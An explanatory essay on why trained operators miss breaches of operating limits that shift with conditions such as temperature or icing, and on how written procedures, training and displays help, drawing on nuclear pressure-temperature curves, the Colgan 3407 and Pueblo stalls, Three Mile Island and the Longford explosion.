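# How Reliably People Notice Breaches of Context-Dependent Operating Limits, and How Procedures Help

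## What a context-dependent limit is and what noticing a breach requires

People who run aircraft, power stations and chemical plants must keep pressures, speeds and temperatures within operating limits. Some operating limits are fixed, such as the maximum load posted in a lift. A context-dependent limit changes with some other condition, such as temperature, icing or the task in hand, so a person cannot tell whether a pressure or speed is acceptable without also knowing that condition.

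Trained operators sometimes miss breaches of context-dependent limits even when their instruments show all the information needed to detect them. Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators disagree about why this happens and how to prevent it. The disagreement also matters to people who supervise AI systems whose permitted behaviour depends on conditions.

A steel pressure vessel can bear less pressure when cold than when hot. An aircraft's wing stalls below a certain speed, meaning that it no longer produces enough lift. Ice on the wing disturbs the airflow and raises that speed, so an airspeed that is safe in clear air can be too slow in freezing cloud. In a batch chemical plant, the highest safe temperature for a vessel depends on its current contents, because a vessel full of unreacted ingredients has far more heat left to release than one in which the reaction is nearly over.

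Each case has a monitored reading, which must stay within the limit, and a condition, which determines the limit at a given moment. The margin is the distance between the reading and the current limit. A breach is a reading outside the current limit, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

### The pressure-temperature curve

The pressure limit on the thick steel vessel around a nuclear reactor's core is a well-documented example. Many steels that stretch before breaking when hot will snap with almost no stretching when cold. *Brittle Fracture* (1993), a U.S. Department of Energy training text for nuclear staff, lists three requirements for a brittle crack: a flaw in the metal, enough stress to deform the tip of the flaw slightly, and a low enough temperature. When all three are present, the crack can run through the steel without warning at about the speed of sound, under stresses well below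 those that would normally bend the metal permanently. Operators cannot rule out every small flaw in a thick wall, but they can control the temperature and the pressure, which supplies much of the stress. The colder the metal, the less pressure they may allow. The dangerous combination is a drop in temperature while the pressure is still high, which can happen during a shutdown or an abnormal cooldown.

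Engineers draw this rule as a curve on a graph, with temperature along the bottom and pressure up the side. The curve rises to the right, and safe operation lies below it. During a planned heatup or cooldown, operators track both readings and compare the pair with the curve. The McGuire nuclear plant sets out this routine in *RCS Pressure and Temperature (P/T) Limits* (RCS stands for reactor coolant system).

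The *Braidwood Unit 2 Pressure and Temperature Limits Report (PTLR)*, from a plant in Illinois, gives the curve as numbers. These are some of its maximum pressures, in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig):

| Coolant temperature | Temperature steady | Cooling at 100°F per hour | Heating at 100°F per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°F | 882 | 788 | 879 |
| 100°F | 1,224 | 1,224 | 957 |
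| 150°F | 2,292 | 2,292 | 1,422 |

The pressure limit depends on how fast the temperature is changing as well as on the temperature itself. At 150°F, a pressure of 1,800 psig is well inside the limit if the temperature is steady, but exceeds it by 378 psi if the crew is heating the plant at the fastest permitted rate. Heating and cooling need separate curves because the temperature gradient through the vessel wall reverses between them, and the region in tension moves from one face of the wall to the other.

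The curve also shifts to the right as the vessel ages, because neutrons from the core make the steel more brittle. A pressure that was acceptable at 100°F in a new vessel may not be acceptable in an old one. Staff periodically test samples of the vessel material and adjust the curve to match. Writing for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, Wall (2026) explains in *Perry Nuclear Power Plant, Unit No. 1* that a licence change moved the Ohio plant's curves into a separate report. The plant sets the limits in that report afresh for each period of neutron exposure. An operator who has memorised a number from an old curve may therefore have the wrong limit.

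A pressure limit from one plant can be unsafe at another, even at the same temperature. The NRC reported that in November 1981, pressure in the Turkey Point Unit 4 reactor in Florida reached 1,100 psig at 110°F, more than twice the 480 psig that its limits allowed at that temperature. Braidwood's present curve allows 1,362 psig at 110°F when the temperature is steady.

### The arithmetic of a moving limit

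Write *c* for the condition, *x* for the monitored reading and *L(c)* for the limit that applies under that condition. The margin *m* is then

*m = L(c) − x*

and a breach is any moment at which *m* is below zero. For a minimum, such as an aircraft's lowest safe speed, the subtraction runs the other way. A fixed limit is the special case in which *L* is the same for every *c*, and there the margin changes only when the reading does.

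In an invented example, a vessel's pressure limit is *L* = 400 + 10(*T* − 100), where *T* is the temperature in degrees, and its pressure holds steady at 600. At 130 degrees the limit is 700 and the margin is 100. When the vessel cools to 120 degrees, the margin falls to zero. At 115 degrees the limit is 550, so the vessel is 50 over it. Someone watching the pressure gauge sees no change, and an alarm fixed at 700 never sounds.

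Now suppose that the thermometer reads 12 degrees too high. When the true temperature is 115 degrees, it shows 127, and the limit at 127 degrees is 670. The crew calculates correctly from that reading and gets a margin of 70, but the real margin is minus 50. The thermometer error shifted the apparent margin by 120 and hid the breach. An error of 12 in the pressure gauge would have shifted it by only 12.

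A small error in measuring the condition shifts the apparent margin by that error multiplied by the slope of the curve. On Braidwood's steady-temperature curve, the limit rises by about 6 psi per degree near 60°F and about 35 psi per degree near 150°F, so a thermometer that is off by 5°F shifts the margin by about 30 psi at the lower temperature and 175 psi at the higher. Braidwood's published curves contain no allowance for instrument error. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Minimum Pressurization-Temperature Curves* (1993), the curves operators use do include one, so someone has to estimate the thermometer's possible error before the crew takes a reading.

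### The steps of detection

To notice a breach of a context-dependent limit, a person has to:

1. know that the limit exists;
2. know which condition governs it;
3. read both the condition and the monitored reading, from instruments that are right;
4. work out the limit that applies now;
5. compare the reading with it;
6. say something, or act.

With a fixed limit, the operator has no governing condition to remember and no current value to work out, and the limit can be painted on the gauge as a red line. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), which counts operator errors, lists checking a pressure against a set number and checking pressure and temperature against the curve as separate tasks. Licensed crews in its data made no errors in 256 curve checks, so reading the graph is probably not the hard part for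 professionals, though thinking to look at it may be.

Human reliability analysis, the engineering discipline that estimates how often people fail at defined tasks, also studies the mental work behind such a check. The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, a 2021 guide to the discipline, describes detection as starting before the operator perceives anything. The operator first needs a mental model of the target: what it looks like, where to find it, and what would count as having found it. Only then does the operator attend to the right sources, perceive and classify the information, verify it, and remember it or pass it on. Experienced staff detect alarms this way too, because they already have an idea of what alarms mean.

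In the same guide, the NRC treats judging whether conditions are within acceptable limits as part of a separate mental function, understanding. That division suits a context-dependent limit less well than a fixed limit with an alarm, because the breach gives the operator nothing to perceive. When the invented vessel cools past 120 degrees, no needle jumps and no lamp comes on. The operator has to do a subtraction to find the breach, and needs some reason to do it.

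A comparison is a prompted check when a procedure step, a checklist or an alarm tells the operator to make it. Noticing a breach without such a prompt is unprompted monitoring, and the rules for real plants don't prompt every comparison. The Perry licence applies the pressure and temperature limits "at all times", yet it requires the routine check of the two readings only during heatup, cooldown and pressure or leak testing. This is reasonable because the vessel is far too hot for brittle fracture at full power, and McGuire's document ties the check to planned changes in pressure and temperature, when crews expect the margin to change. But the Department of Energy's warning covers abnormal cooldowns as well as planned ones. If the plant cools unexpectedly, the limit still applies, and the operator needs another prompt, such as an emergency procedure or an alarm, or has to think of checking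 without one.

Whichever step fails, the pressure is over the limit and nobody responds. The crew may not have known about the limit, or they may have trusted a faulty thermometer, read the wrong curve, or noticed the breach and said nothing. An investigator who has only the plant's pressure and temperature records cannot tell which of these happened, and each calls for a different remedy.

Even when a crew speaks up, a breach can go unrecognized until someone checks the records. *Clinton Nuclear Plant in Hot Water* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes a startup in Illinois in which workers saw the reactor water warm by 111°F in an hour, when the limit was 100°F. They told the shift manager, who relied on other sensors and let the startup continue. Another worker found the breach in the records four days later. The limit was fixed, and the only difficulty was deciding which reading to believe.

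Operating licences typically give a crew 30 minutes to bring the readings back within limits and 72 hours to establish that the vessel is still sound. McGuire's document requires the assessment even when the crew has already corrected the readings, because the excess stress may have done damage that the gauges don't show. The delay at Clinton meant that nobody met either deadline, though the late assessment found no damage.

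### Misses, false alarms and mode errors

Signal detection theory treats noticing as a decision that people make from noisy evidence. Each time an operator looks, there either is a breach or there is not, and the operator either reports one or stays silent. Silence during a breach is a miss, and a report when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. The theory separates two qualities that a count of misses would combine: sensitivity, which is how well the operator can tell a breach from a safe state, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the operator requires before reporting a breach.

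In another invented example, an operator estimates the margin by eye and speaks up whenever the estimate is below zero. The errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 psi. If the true margin is minus 50, the operator misses the breach about 16 times in 100. If the true margin is plus 50, the operator raises a false alarm equally often. Speaking up at any estimate below 50 would cut the misses to about 2 in 100 but raise the false alarms to 50 in 100. A more accurate estimate reduces both misses and false alarms. With a standard deviation of 25 and the original threshold of zero, both fall to about 2 in 100. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two true margins divided by the standard deviation of the errors. Here it rises from 100/50 = 2 to 100/25 = 4.

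The rarity of breaches makes the criterion harder to choose. If only one look in 1,000 coincides with a real breach, the operator with the 50-psi spread and the threshold at zero raises nearly 190 false alarms for every correct report. Colleagues will not put up with that for long. The obvious adjustment is to wait for stronger evidence before speaking, but then the operator misses more breaches.

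This arithmetic assumes that the operator is comparing the pressure with the temperature. An operator who never does so has no threshold to adjust, so encouragement to speak up sooner will not help. The NRC's guide covers both kinds of problem. It lists several causes of failed detection, including signals that are too weak or buried in noise, expectations that the operator does not adjust to the situation, and alertness that fades after sustained effort or long spells with no signal, which are normal in a well-run plant.

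Psychologists use the term mode error for a mistake made when the same reading or action means different things in different system states. Some airliners have one autopilot knob that sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another, so a pilot who dials the right number in the wrong mode gets a very different descent. A crew could make the same kind of mistake with Braidwood's reading of 1,800 psig at 150°F. It breaches the limit during rapid heating, but an operator thinking of the cooldown curve would accept it.

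The comparison is imperfect. Somebody or something usually switches a system from one mode to another, and designers can put a lamp on the panel to show which mode is active. There is no such switch when a vessel cools by a degree a minute. The crew already has the relevant indicator, the thermometer, and may have been watching it all along without connecting the temperature to the pressure.

### Four views of what prevents missed breaches

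One answer is to have the procedure call for the comparison when the condition is changing, because people compare readings reliably when a written step tells them to. Others emphasise understanding, arguing that an operator who knows why cold steel is brittle will think of the temperature even when no written step mentions it. Accident investigators often conclude that the organisation failed to set the limit or to tell the operators about it, in which case no amount of care at the controls would have helped. Some engineers would give the comparison to a machine, which can monitor both readings continuously without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

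People who hold these views often combine them, and so do plant operators. According to the NRC, when American regulators and operators took up the problem of excess pressure in cold vessels in 1976, operators of most plants proposed relief valves with a low-pressure setting that staff would switch on by hand, backed by procedures and licence conditions. Braidwood uses the same combination. Its two valves open at 620 and 695 psig between 60 and 300°F, below every point on the vessel's own curve, and written procedures require the crew to arm the system whenever the coolant is below 350°F. Turkey Point had an automatic system for the same purpose, but it failed to operate in both of the plant's overpressure events in November 1981.

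## The case for procedures that ask for the check at the right moment

The error-free curve checks in Park and colleagues' data suggest that people compare readings well when prompted. Supporters of written procedures infer that a crew that missed a limit probably never made the comparison, and they look for the step that should have prompted it. That step may be missing, may come before the condition has changed, or may call for the reading but not the condition. A company can correct any of these faults in a few weeks by rewriting a page, whereas changing how a whole workforce pays attention takes much longer and may not work.

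The case for these procedures applies to careful operators too. A NASA scientist told a public hearing in 2009 that people have limited attention and must choose where to direct it, so monitoring takes active effort and gets harder when something interrupts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, included the testimony in its letter *Safety Recommendation* (2010). A well-timed step in a procedure helps the operator decide where to direct attention.

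### Colgan Air 3407

The hearing concerned the crash of a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400, a twin-engined turboprop airliner, on the night of 12 February 2009. The plane was flying from Newark to Buffalo when it crashed into a house about five miles from Buffalo's airport, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The Q400 has an unusual control called the reference speeds switch, which pilots turn to "increase" before they fly into icing conditions. This raises the speed at which the stick shaker starts vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall. On the accident aircraft, the increase was about 15 knots. The top of the low-speed cue, a red and black bar on the airspeed display, marks the shaker speed and moves up with it. The switch does not change the speed at which the pilots plan to land, which they obtain separately and mark on the display with a movable pointer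 called a bug.

A Colgan crew therefore had to enter the icing condition twice. The captain turned the switch to increase during the climb. The first officer sent the landing details by datalink to a company that calculated landing speeds for Colgan, but her message included neither keyword for ice, "icing" or "eice". The reply gave a reference speed of 118 knots, but with either keyword it would have been 138. She relayed the lower speed to the captain, who did not question it.

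| Switch position | Shaker starts at | Margin at 118 knots | Margin at 138 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | about 116 knots | +2 | +22 |
| Increase | 131 knots | −13 | +7 |

The captain had raised the warning speed with the switch, and the crew then planned a landing speed below it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Colgan Air Flight 3407, N200WQ* describes a rushed approach. The aircraft was flying at 184 knots, about 50 knots too fast for its position. The captain reduced power and lowered the landing gear, and the speed fell by 50 knots in 21 seconds. The low-speed cue began to rise on both pilots' displays 18 seconds before the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started. The nose pitched up from 3 to 9 degrees as the autopilot tried to hold altitude, and the airspeed digits turned red at the warning speed. Neither pilot remarked on any of this. At 131 knots the stick shaker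 started and the autopilot disconnected.

The wing was not close to stalling. The FAA puts its actual stall speed that night at 111 knots, and the ice had barely affected its performance. The captain needed to lower the nose and add full power. Instead he added only some power and pulled back on the control column with 37 pounds of force. The pull raised the load on the wing to about 1.4 times normal, the speed dropped to 125 knots, and the wing stalled. The stick pusher, a device that pushes the nose down, then activated three times. Each time he pulled against it, finally with 160 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the ground 27 seconds after the shaker started.

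NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc* gives the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause of the crash and lists four contributing factors. One is Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. The others are the crew's failure to watch the airspeed against the rising low-speed cue, their conversation about personal matters when the rules allowed only essential talk, and the captain's poor management of the flight. So the missing check did not cause the crash by itself. If the captain had pushed the control column forward, the crew would probably have landed safely.

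But the mismatch explains why the warning came when it did. FlightGlobal reported Colgan's view that a shaker starting above the speed the pilots had set "most likely surprised the crew". The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* describes the captain's inputs as consistent with startle and confusion, and finds that neither pilot considered the position of the switch when the shaker started.

It also finds that neither Colgan's procedures nor its training specifically required pilots to check the speed bugs against the switch. The company's manual mentioned the switch directly only in a caution for takeoff, and otherwise covered it under general checks of the ice protection system. On the approach checklist, both pilots confirmed the bugs by saying "set", which pilots could say honestly even if both displays had the wrong speed.

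Supporters of procedures can also point out that Colgan pilots interviewed after the accident knew what the switch did, though some expected to turn it off before landing. One had turned it off after leaving the ice and planned to add 20 knots "mentally" if ice came back. The accident crew also had a reminder in front of them, since the words "INCR REF SPEED" stayed lit on the centre panel as long as the switch was at increase. But the message had been lit since the climb, so it did little to show them when to act on it.

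Eight days after the crash, Colgan sent its pilots a bulletin of cautions about the switch, one of which described this mismatch. On 10 March the shaker started on another Colgan Q400 as it descended into Burlington, Vermont. The captain had briefed the normal landing speeds and meant to turn the switch off before the approach, but forgot, and the first officer did not notice. She pushed the column forward, applied full power and landed safely. Colgan then added a line to the approach checklist, "ref speeds switch – as req'd", which both pilots had to answer, and told them to use only icing speeds when the switch was set to increase.

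One flight is too little evidence to conclude that the caution failed, and nobody has published a count of mismatches before and after the change to show whether the new checklist line fixed the problem. The new line also had a weakness, because a pilot can answer "as required" without looking at the speed bug. Another airline, with ten years' experience of the Q400, had its pilots mark both the normal and the icing speed on every approach, so they did not have to reset anything if conditions changed. The NTSB asked the FAA to require all operators of such aircraft to match the bugs to the switch.

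### A correction in the manual that nobody applied

Four years before the Colgan crash, a Cessna Citation 560 business jet stalled on approach to Pueblo, Colorado, killing all eight people on board. The pilots' manuals did contain the correction. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that pilots had to add 8 knots to the landing reference speed whenever ice remained on the wings or could be expected there. The manuals also explained, in both a caution and a warning, that ice raises the stall speed.

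The captain remarked that some ice was still on the wing. About a minute later, the first officer gave the reference speed as 96 knots. With ice on the wing it should have been 104, but neither pilot mentions an increase on the cockpit recording. They let the aircraft slow below 96 knots while they were briefing a runway that air traffic control had assigned several minutes earlier, and the aircraft stalled at about 90 knots.

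| | Colgan Air 3407 | Citation 560 at Pueblo |
|---|---|---|
| Reference speed the crew used | 118 knots | 96 knots |
| Reference speed corrected for ice | 138 knots | 104 knots |
| Stall warning | At 131 knots | No evidence of one; design value about 86 knots |
| Speed at the stall | About 125 knots, while pulling up | About 90 knots |
| Correction for ice | Needed a keyword in the datalink request | Pilots added 8 knots themselves |

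The Pueblo accident is evidence against the simple argument that people will apply a limit if it is written down. Supporters of procedures can reply that a rule in a manual doesn't prompt the pilot to apply it when it matters. A pilot who has to remember the correction and then calculate it can make a mistake at either step.

That reply does not explain what happened with the deice boots, which are rubber strips on the wing that inflate to break off ice. Company procedures required pilots to run them while lowering the landing gear and flaps if they could see any ice. The first officer suggested this seconds before the stall, and nothing indicates that the crew did it. The procedure called for the right action at about the right moment, and a busy crew still did not take it then. The NTSB could not establish exactly why, but found that simulator instructors might not have been emphasising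 these steps.

The aircraft stalled at a speed 9 knots above the one the manufacturer's figures predicted for an iced wing. A procedure step is less useful when the limit printed in it is wrong, and the published limit here was too low for the ice that had formed. Adding 8 knots would still have helped if the crew had then held the higher speed.

Lapses like these are common in accidents. In a 1994 review of 37 major accidents involving flight crews, the same board found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31. It chose the flights because they had crashed, so the figure doesn't show how often crews monitor badly and still land safely.

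### Three Mile Island and the boiling point of water

The limit that the crew missed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was the boiling point of water. The reactor's cooling water runs at between 500 and 600°F, and high pressure keeps it liquid, much as in a pressure cooker (*an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened*, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979). Water boils at nearly 650°F at the plant's normal pressure of about 2,155 psi, but at about 545°F at 1,000 psi. Water at 580°F is therefore nearly 70 degrees below boiling at normal pressure, but will start to boil before the pressure has fallen by half.

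Here temperature is the monitored reading and pressure sets its limit, whereas on the reactor vessel's brittle-fracture curve, temperature sets the limit on pressure. Operators have to satisfy both rules using the same two gauges, keeping the pressure low enough that cold steel doesn't fracture and high enough that hot water doesn't boil.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure reached 2,255 psi, 100 psi above normal, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open and the reactor began losing water, while a light in the control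 room suggested that the valve had shut.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. But the operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, concluded that the system was becoming too full, and cut the flow back. They expected a leak to lower the level, but because this leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The falling pressure had also lowered the boiling point to the temperature of the water, so steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed the level higher still. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

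The crew at Three Mile Island had readings of both pressure and temperature, and a falling pressure with a steady temperature should have alerted them, but no instrument showed how far the water was from boiling. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators had never been specifically trained on the dangers of water reaching its boiling point in the core, although they were generally familiar with the idea. People who put training first can cite this finding, but supporters of procedures argue that the operators already had the general idea and that nothing in front of them prompted them to use it when it mattered.

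Operators at another plant had already made a similar mistake. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, describes an event there in September 1977 that began in almost the same way, with a loss of water to the steam generator and a relief valve that stayed open. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, questioned how operators would respond to a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure, and sent a report to the reactor's manufacturer in April 1978. According to the Kemeny Commission, the manufacturer took nine months to answer and never passed the concern on to the plants.

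### From events to symptoms

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plants organised their emergency procedures by event. Operators first had to decide what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and then open the procedure for it. An operator who made the wrong diagnosis would follow the wrong instructions. The crew at Three Mile Island believed they had too much water when they had too little, so a procedure for loss of coolant was of little use to them.

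Symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings. If the coolant is too close to boiling, the operators add water, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a fault that nobody has thought of. Nuclear Engineering International describes procedures of this kind shared by owners of boiling-water reactors, a different design from Three Mile Island's. Those procedures apply even in sequences of events that risk analysts consider very unlikely.

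Besides removing the need for a diagnosis, the change let operators check a context-dependent limit against a fixed number. Soon after the accident, the NRC told plants of the same design when their operators could cut back emergency water. One condition that allowed this was that the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the coolant had been at least 50°F below the boiling point for its current pressure. The NRC also required plants to install a display of that margin. In the notation used earlier, *L(c)* is the boiling point at the current pressure, *x* is the coolant temperature, and the display shows *m*, the difference between them. The boiling point still changes with pressure, but the operator can follow a fixed rule of keeping the water on whenever the displayed margin is below 50°F.

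The regulator then made plants rewrite their emergency procedures. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, a letter of December 1982 required every plant to submit a package showing how it would upgrade them. *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants* gives two of the aims, which were to cover the milder and more likely emergencies that earlier procedures had left out and to bring in good practice from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

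The reasoning behind symptom-based procedures is strong, but it came from an accident and from engineering argument. The same is true of much of the early advice on wording. Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, based their recommendations on "established presentation principles" and on faults they found in existing procedures. That was a sensible way to write guidance quickly, but it does not measure how many missed limits the guidance prevents.

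### How to write the step

Much of the detailed advice is in the *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992), which the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) produced for its own sites. Its reference list contains two departmental orders and nine NRC guides, evaluations and checklists. EFCOG's *HPI Crosswalk with DOE documents* (2019) notes that the department has archived the guide. However, newer manuals cover many of the same features, such as *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021) from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group.

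A step that depends on a condition should state the condition before the action, in the form "IF (or WHEN) something is so, THEN do this." By convention, writers use WHEN for something they expect to happen and IF for something that may not. A suitable step for the Q400 might be "IF the reference speeds switch is at INCREASE, THEN set the speed bug to the icing speed." DOE tells writers to avoid "unless" and "except", and not to mix AND with OR. In "IF A OR B AND C", one reader may act on A alone while another waits for C.

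Some experimental evidence supports setting conditions out in this way. In *Written Information* (1973), Wright and Reid gave people the same complicated rules as official-sounding prose, a flowchart, a list of short sentences or a table. People given the prose were slower and made more mistakes. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, and the experiment did not test the capital letters or the ban on "unless", which rest on expert practice.

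For conditions that can arise at any point in a task, DOE recommends a continuous step, which stays in force while the operator carries out other steps. An example is "IF at any time during steps 9 to 17 the temperature falls below 150°F, THEN check the pressure limit." The writer puts this step where it first applies, repeats it on later pages, and tells the operator when it ends.

This is the weakest kind of prompt, because the operator has to keep watching unprompted after reading it. In laboratory work on remembering to do things later, Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998, *Prospective Memory*) found that reminding people only of the cue they were waiting for did not help them act on it, while reminding them of both the cue and the action did. That favours repeating the whole step rather than only telling the operator to watch the temperature. Nobody has shown how often to repeat it in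 a control room.

A caution should come immediately before the step it concerns, on the same page, and describe the hazard and what will happen if the reader ignores it. DOE also says it should not contain an instruction, since people may read cautions as background and skip the action. Colgan's takeoff caution broke that rule because it included an instruction for pilots to make sure the switch was off.

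Experimental evidence supports the advice on placement. In *Effectiveness of Warnings*, Wogalter and colleagues (1987) had students carry out a chemistry task, and more of them put on protective gear when the warning came before the instructions than when it came after. The emphasis on consequences rests more on experience. DOE cites an industry study that attributed a quarter of human performance events to a lack of proper warnings and cautions, a judgment reviewers made after the events. DOE also advises against using too many warnings and cautions, because readers stop noticing them.

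A step that asks for a check should print the acceptable range in the units shown on the instrument, require no mental arithmetic, and state what to do if the reading is outside the range. "Add 8 knots if there is ice" is a poor instruction because it leaves the arithmetic to the reader, so a card that lists both speeds is better.

Degani and Wiener (1990) reached a similar conclusion about spoken checklists in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA. They watched airline crews at work, interviewed pilots and read accident and incident reports. They recommended that pilots answer with the actual status or value of an item rather than "checked" or "set". Some pilots had told them that they had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one because they expected it to be there. Pilots who have to read out "increase, 138" are less likely to make this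 mistake. The recommendation is based on observation and interviews, which are good ways to find out how checklists fail but do not measure how much a different response would help.

Printing a fixed limit can also do harm when the actual limit changes with conditions. A DOE sample record sheet lists a pressure of 285 to 295 psig on one line and a temperature of 345 to 355°F on another. This layout works when both ranges are fixed. For a vessel with a pressure-temperature curve, it would let an operator initial two readings that are each in range without comparing them.

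Vessey (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, reviewed experiments on tables and graphs and attributed their mixed results to differences in the tasks. People do better with tables when they need a particular value, and with graphs when they need to see a trend or relationship. An operator who needs to know the limit at 100°F should therefore have a table, while one checking whether the plant is drifting towards the limit is better off plotting the readings on a graph of the limit.

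Estimating a limit between the rows of a table can produce an unsafe value. Braidwood's steady-temperature limits are 1,224 psig at 100°F and 2,292 psig at 150°F. An operator who interpolates linearly to find the limit at 110°F will get about 1,438 psig, which is 76 psi above the true limit of 1,362. The estimate is too high because the limit curve gets steeper as temperature rises, so a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above it. The remedy is to print closely spaced rows and tell operators to use the limit for the next lower temperature listed.

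Large tables and graphs usually go in an appendix, but DOE strongly discourages sending readers to another part of a document, because they may lose their place or miss a caution that applies to the section they turn to. Experts have good reason to worry about this, though DOE's guide offers no experiment that measures the problem. Computer-based procedures can avoid it by showing the current limit within the step.

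**Recording.** When a step asks for a flow rate, DOE suggests printing blanks for the required value, the actual value and the operator's initials. A context-dependent limit needs one more blank, for the condition. The following readings are invented, but the limits come from Braidwood's curve for cooling at 100°F per hour. Suppose that the automatic relief valves are out of action:

| Time | Coolant temperature | Highest pressure allowed | Actual pressure | Margin |
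|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 100°F | 1,224 psig | 900 psig | +324 |
| 02:24 | 60°F | 788 psig | 900 psig | −112 |

An operator who logged only the pressure would have written 900 twice. With the temperature and the limit logged beside it, the operator and anyone who later reads or checks the sheet can see that the second reading is a breach. Logging all three seems clearly useful, though the case for it rests on expert practice, and a tired operator can still copy down the numbers without thinking about them.

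Prompts can make crews passive, a risk the NTSB identified at Colgan. The company's procedures required the flying pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from a new altitude, but a manager said the call was not necessary until an automatic alert had sounded. The board warned that crews who work this way may wait for the alert. An operator who gets used to a prompt for every check may look less often when there is none, and a crew with too many prompts will start answering them by rote. Procedure writers therefore have to decide which comparisons need a prompt.

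### Legal duties to write the limit down

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule, in force since 1992, applies to American plants that hold more than specified amounts of hazardous chemicals. Their operating procedures must state the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps needed to correct or avoid a deviation. The employer must certify each year that the procedures are current and accurate.

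Requiring companies to state the consequences is sensible, since an operator who knows that a cold vessel may shatter has a reason to stop and check. But the rule does not specify where in a procedure the limit should appear, which comparison an operator should make, or when. A company could list its limits in a table at the back of a manual that operators seldom open. Local regulators sometimes go further. Contra Costa Health's *Procedures* (2024), guidance from a Californian county with oil refineries, recommends a standard template with consistent wording for steps, warnings and cautions. Even so, a revision can remove an instruction, as happened at the Longford gas plant in Australia before its explosion in 1998.

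A regulator's approval does not guarantee that a procedure includes the right check. The Q400's flight manual, which the FAA required, specified when pilots should use the reference speeds switch and how much they should raise their landing speed. Each airline wrote its own procedures for the switch, consistent with the manual and subject to FAA approval. Colgan's procedures did not include a check of the switch against the speed bugs until after the Burlington flight.

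## The case for teaching operators why the limit exists

A procedure can prompt only the comparisons that its writer thought of. Colgan could add a line about the speed bugs after the Burlington flight exposed the mismatch, but a large plant can get into far more states than anyone can write pages for. Twenty pieces of equipment, each either working or broken, can be in 1,048,576 combinations, even ignoring the temperature and contents of the vessels. Symptom-based procedures make this more manageable because operators don't have to work out which combination has occurred, but someone still has to choose the symptoms.

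People who put understanding first argue that operators need to know what a limit protects. An operator who knows that cold steel can shatter has a reason to think about a vessel whenever it gets cold, even if no procedure mentions it. The same knowledge can stop the operator from taking a dangerous action that looks helpful. The 1998 explosion at an Australian gas plant involved both a failure to recognize the danger of cold steel and a dangerous action that looked helpful.

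### Longford, 25 September 1998

Esso's plant at Longford, east of Melbourne, processed natural gas from offshore wells. In its oldest unit, Gas Plant 1, the gas passed through towers called absorbers, where a cold, light oil soaked up the heavier hydrocarbons. The plant then heated the oil to drive off the hydrocarbons and pumped it back for reuse. On the way, the hot oil warmed a series of heat exchangers. One of them, GP905, normally ran at about 100°C and had no other source of heat.

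During the night before the accident, unusually large amounts of cold liquid condensed out of the gas. A faulty valve made the temperature in one absorber hard to control, and by 05:51 the liquid level had risen above the range of its gauge. Liquid probably began spilling into the oil stream. When the shift changed at 07:00, the outgoing operator didn't tell the incoming one about the cold or the high level.

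The temperatures below come from the Royal Commission that investigated the accident, which reconstructed them by computer simulation.

| Time | What happened | Temperature of GP905 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Hot oil circulates | About 100°C |
| 08:19 to 08:30 | The oil pumps stop, and cold liquid keeps flowing | Starts to fall |
| About 09:00 | Ice has formed on the exchangers | About −20°C |
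| About 09:30 | Operators are still trying to restart the pumps | About −48°C |
| 11:14 | The crew finishes shutting off the gas, with the vessel still under pressure | About −48°C |
| About 12:17 | A pump restarts and hot oil enters | Rises unevenly |
| 12:25 | GP905 breaks open | |

The operators had many problems to deal with that morning. A neighbouring exchanger, GP922, began leaking at about the time the oil stopped flowing. Another unit shut down, and its control system raised an alarm every few minutes. One pump ran dry until it smoked, and its stop button did not work. When the leak from GP922 got worse, the acting supervisor decided to shut down Gas Plant 1.

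Operators and supervisors then spent about an hour at GP922, cleaning up the spill and working out how to stop the leak. They could see the ice, but they regarded the loss of oil flow as a production problem. At around noon they decided to warm GP922 by restarting the oil. Some of the hot oil reached GP905 and heated one part of the vessel while another stayed cold. This put increasing stress on a weld between the two parts until it cracked.

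The break released more than 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The cloud drifted towards gas-fired heaters about 170 metres away and caught fire. Peter Wilson and John Lowery died, and eight other people were injured. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, at a cost of about $1.3 billion.

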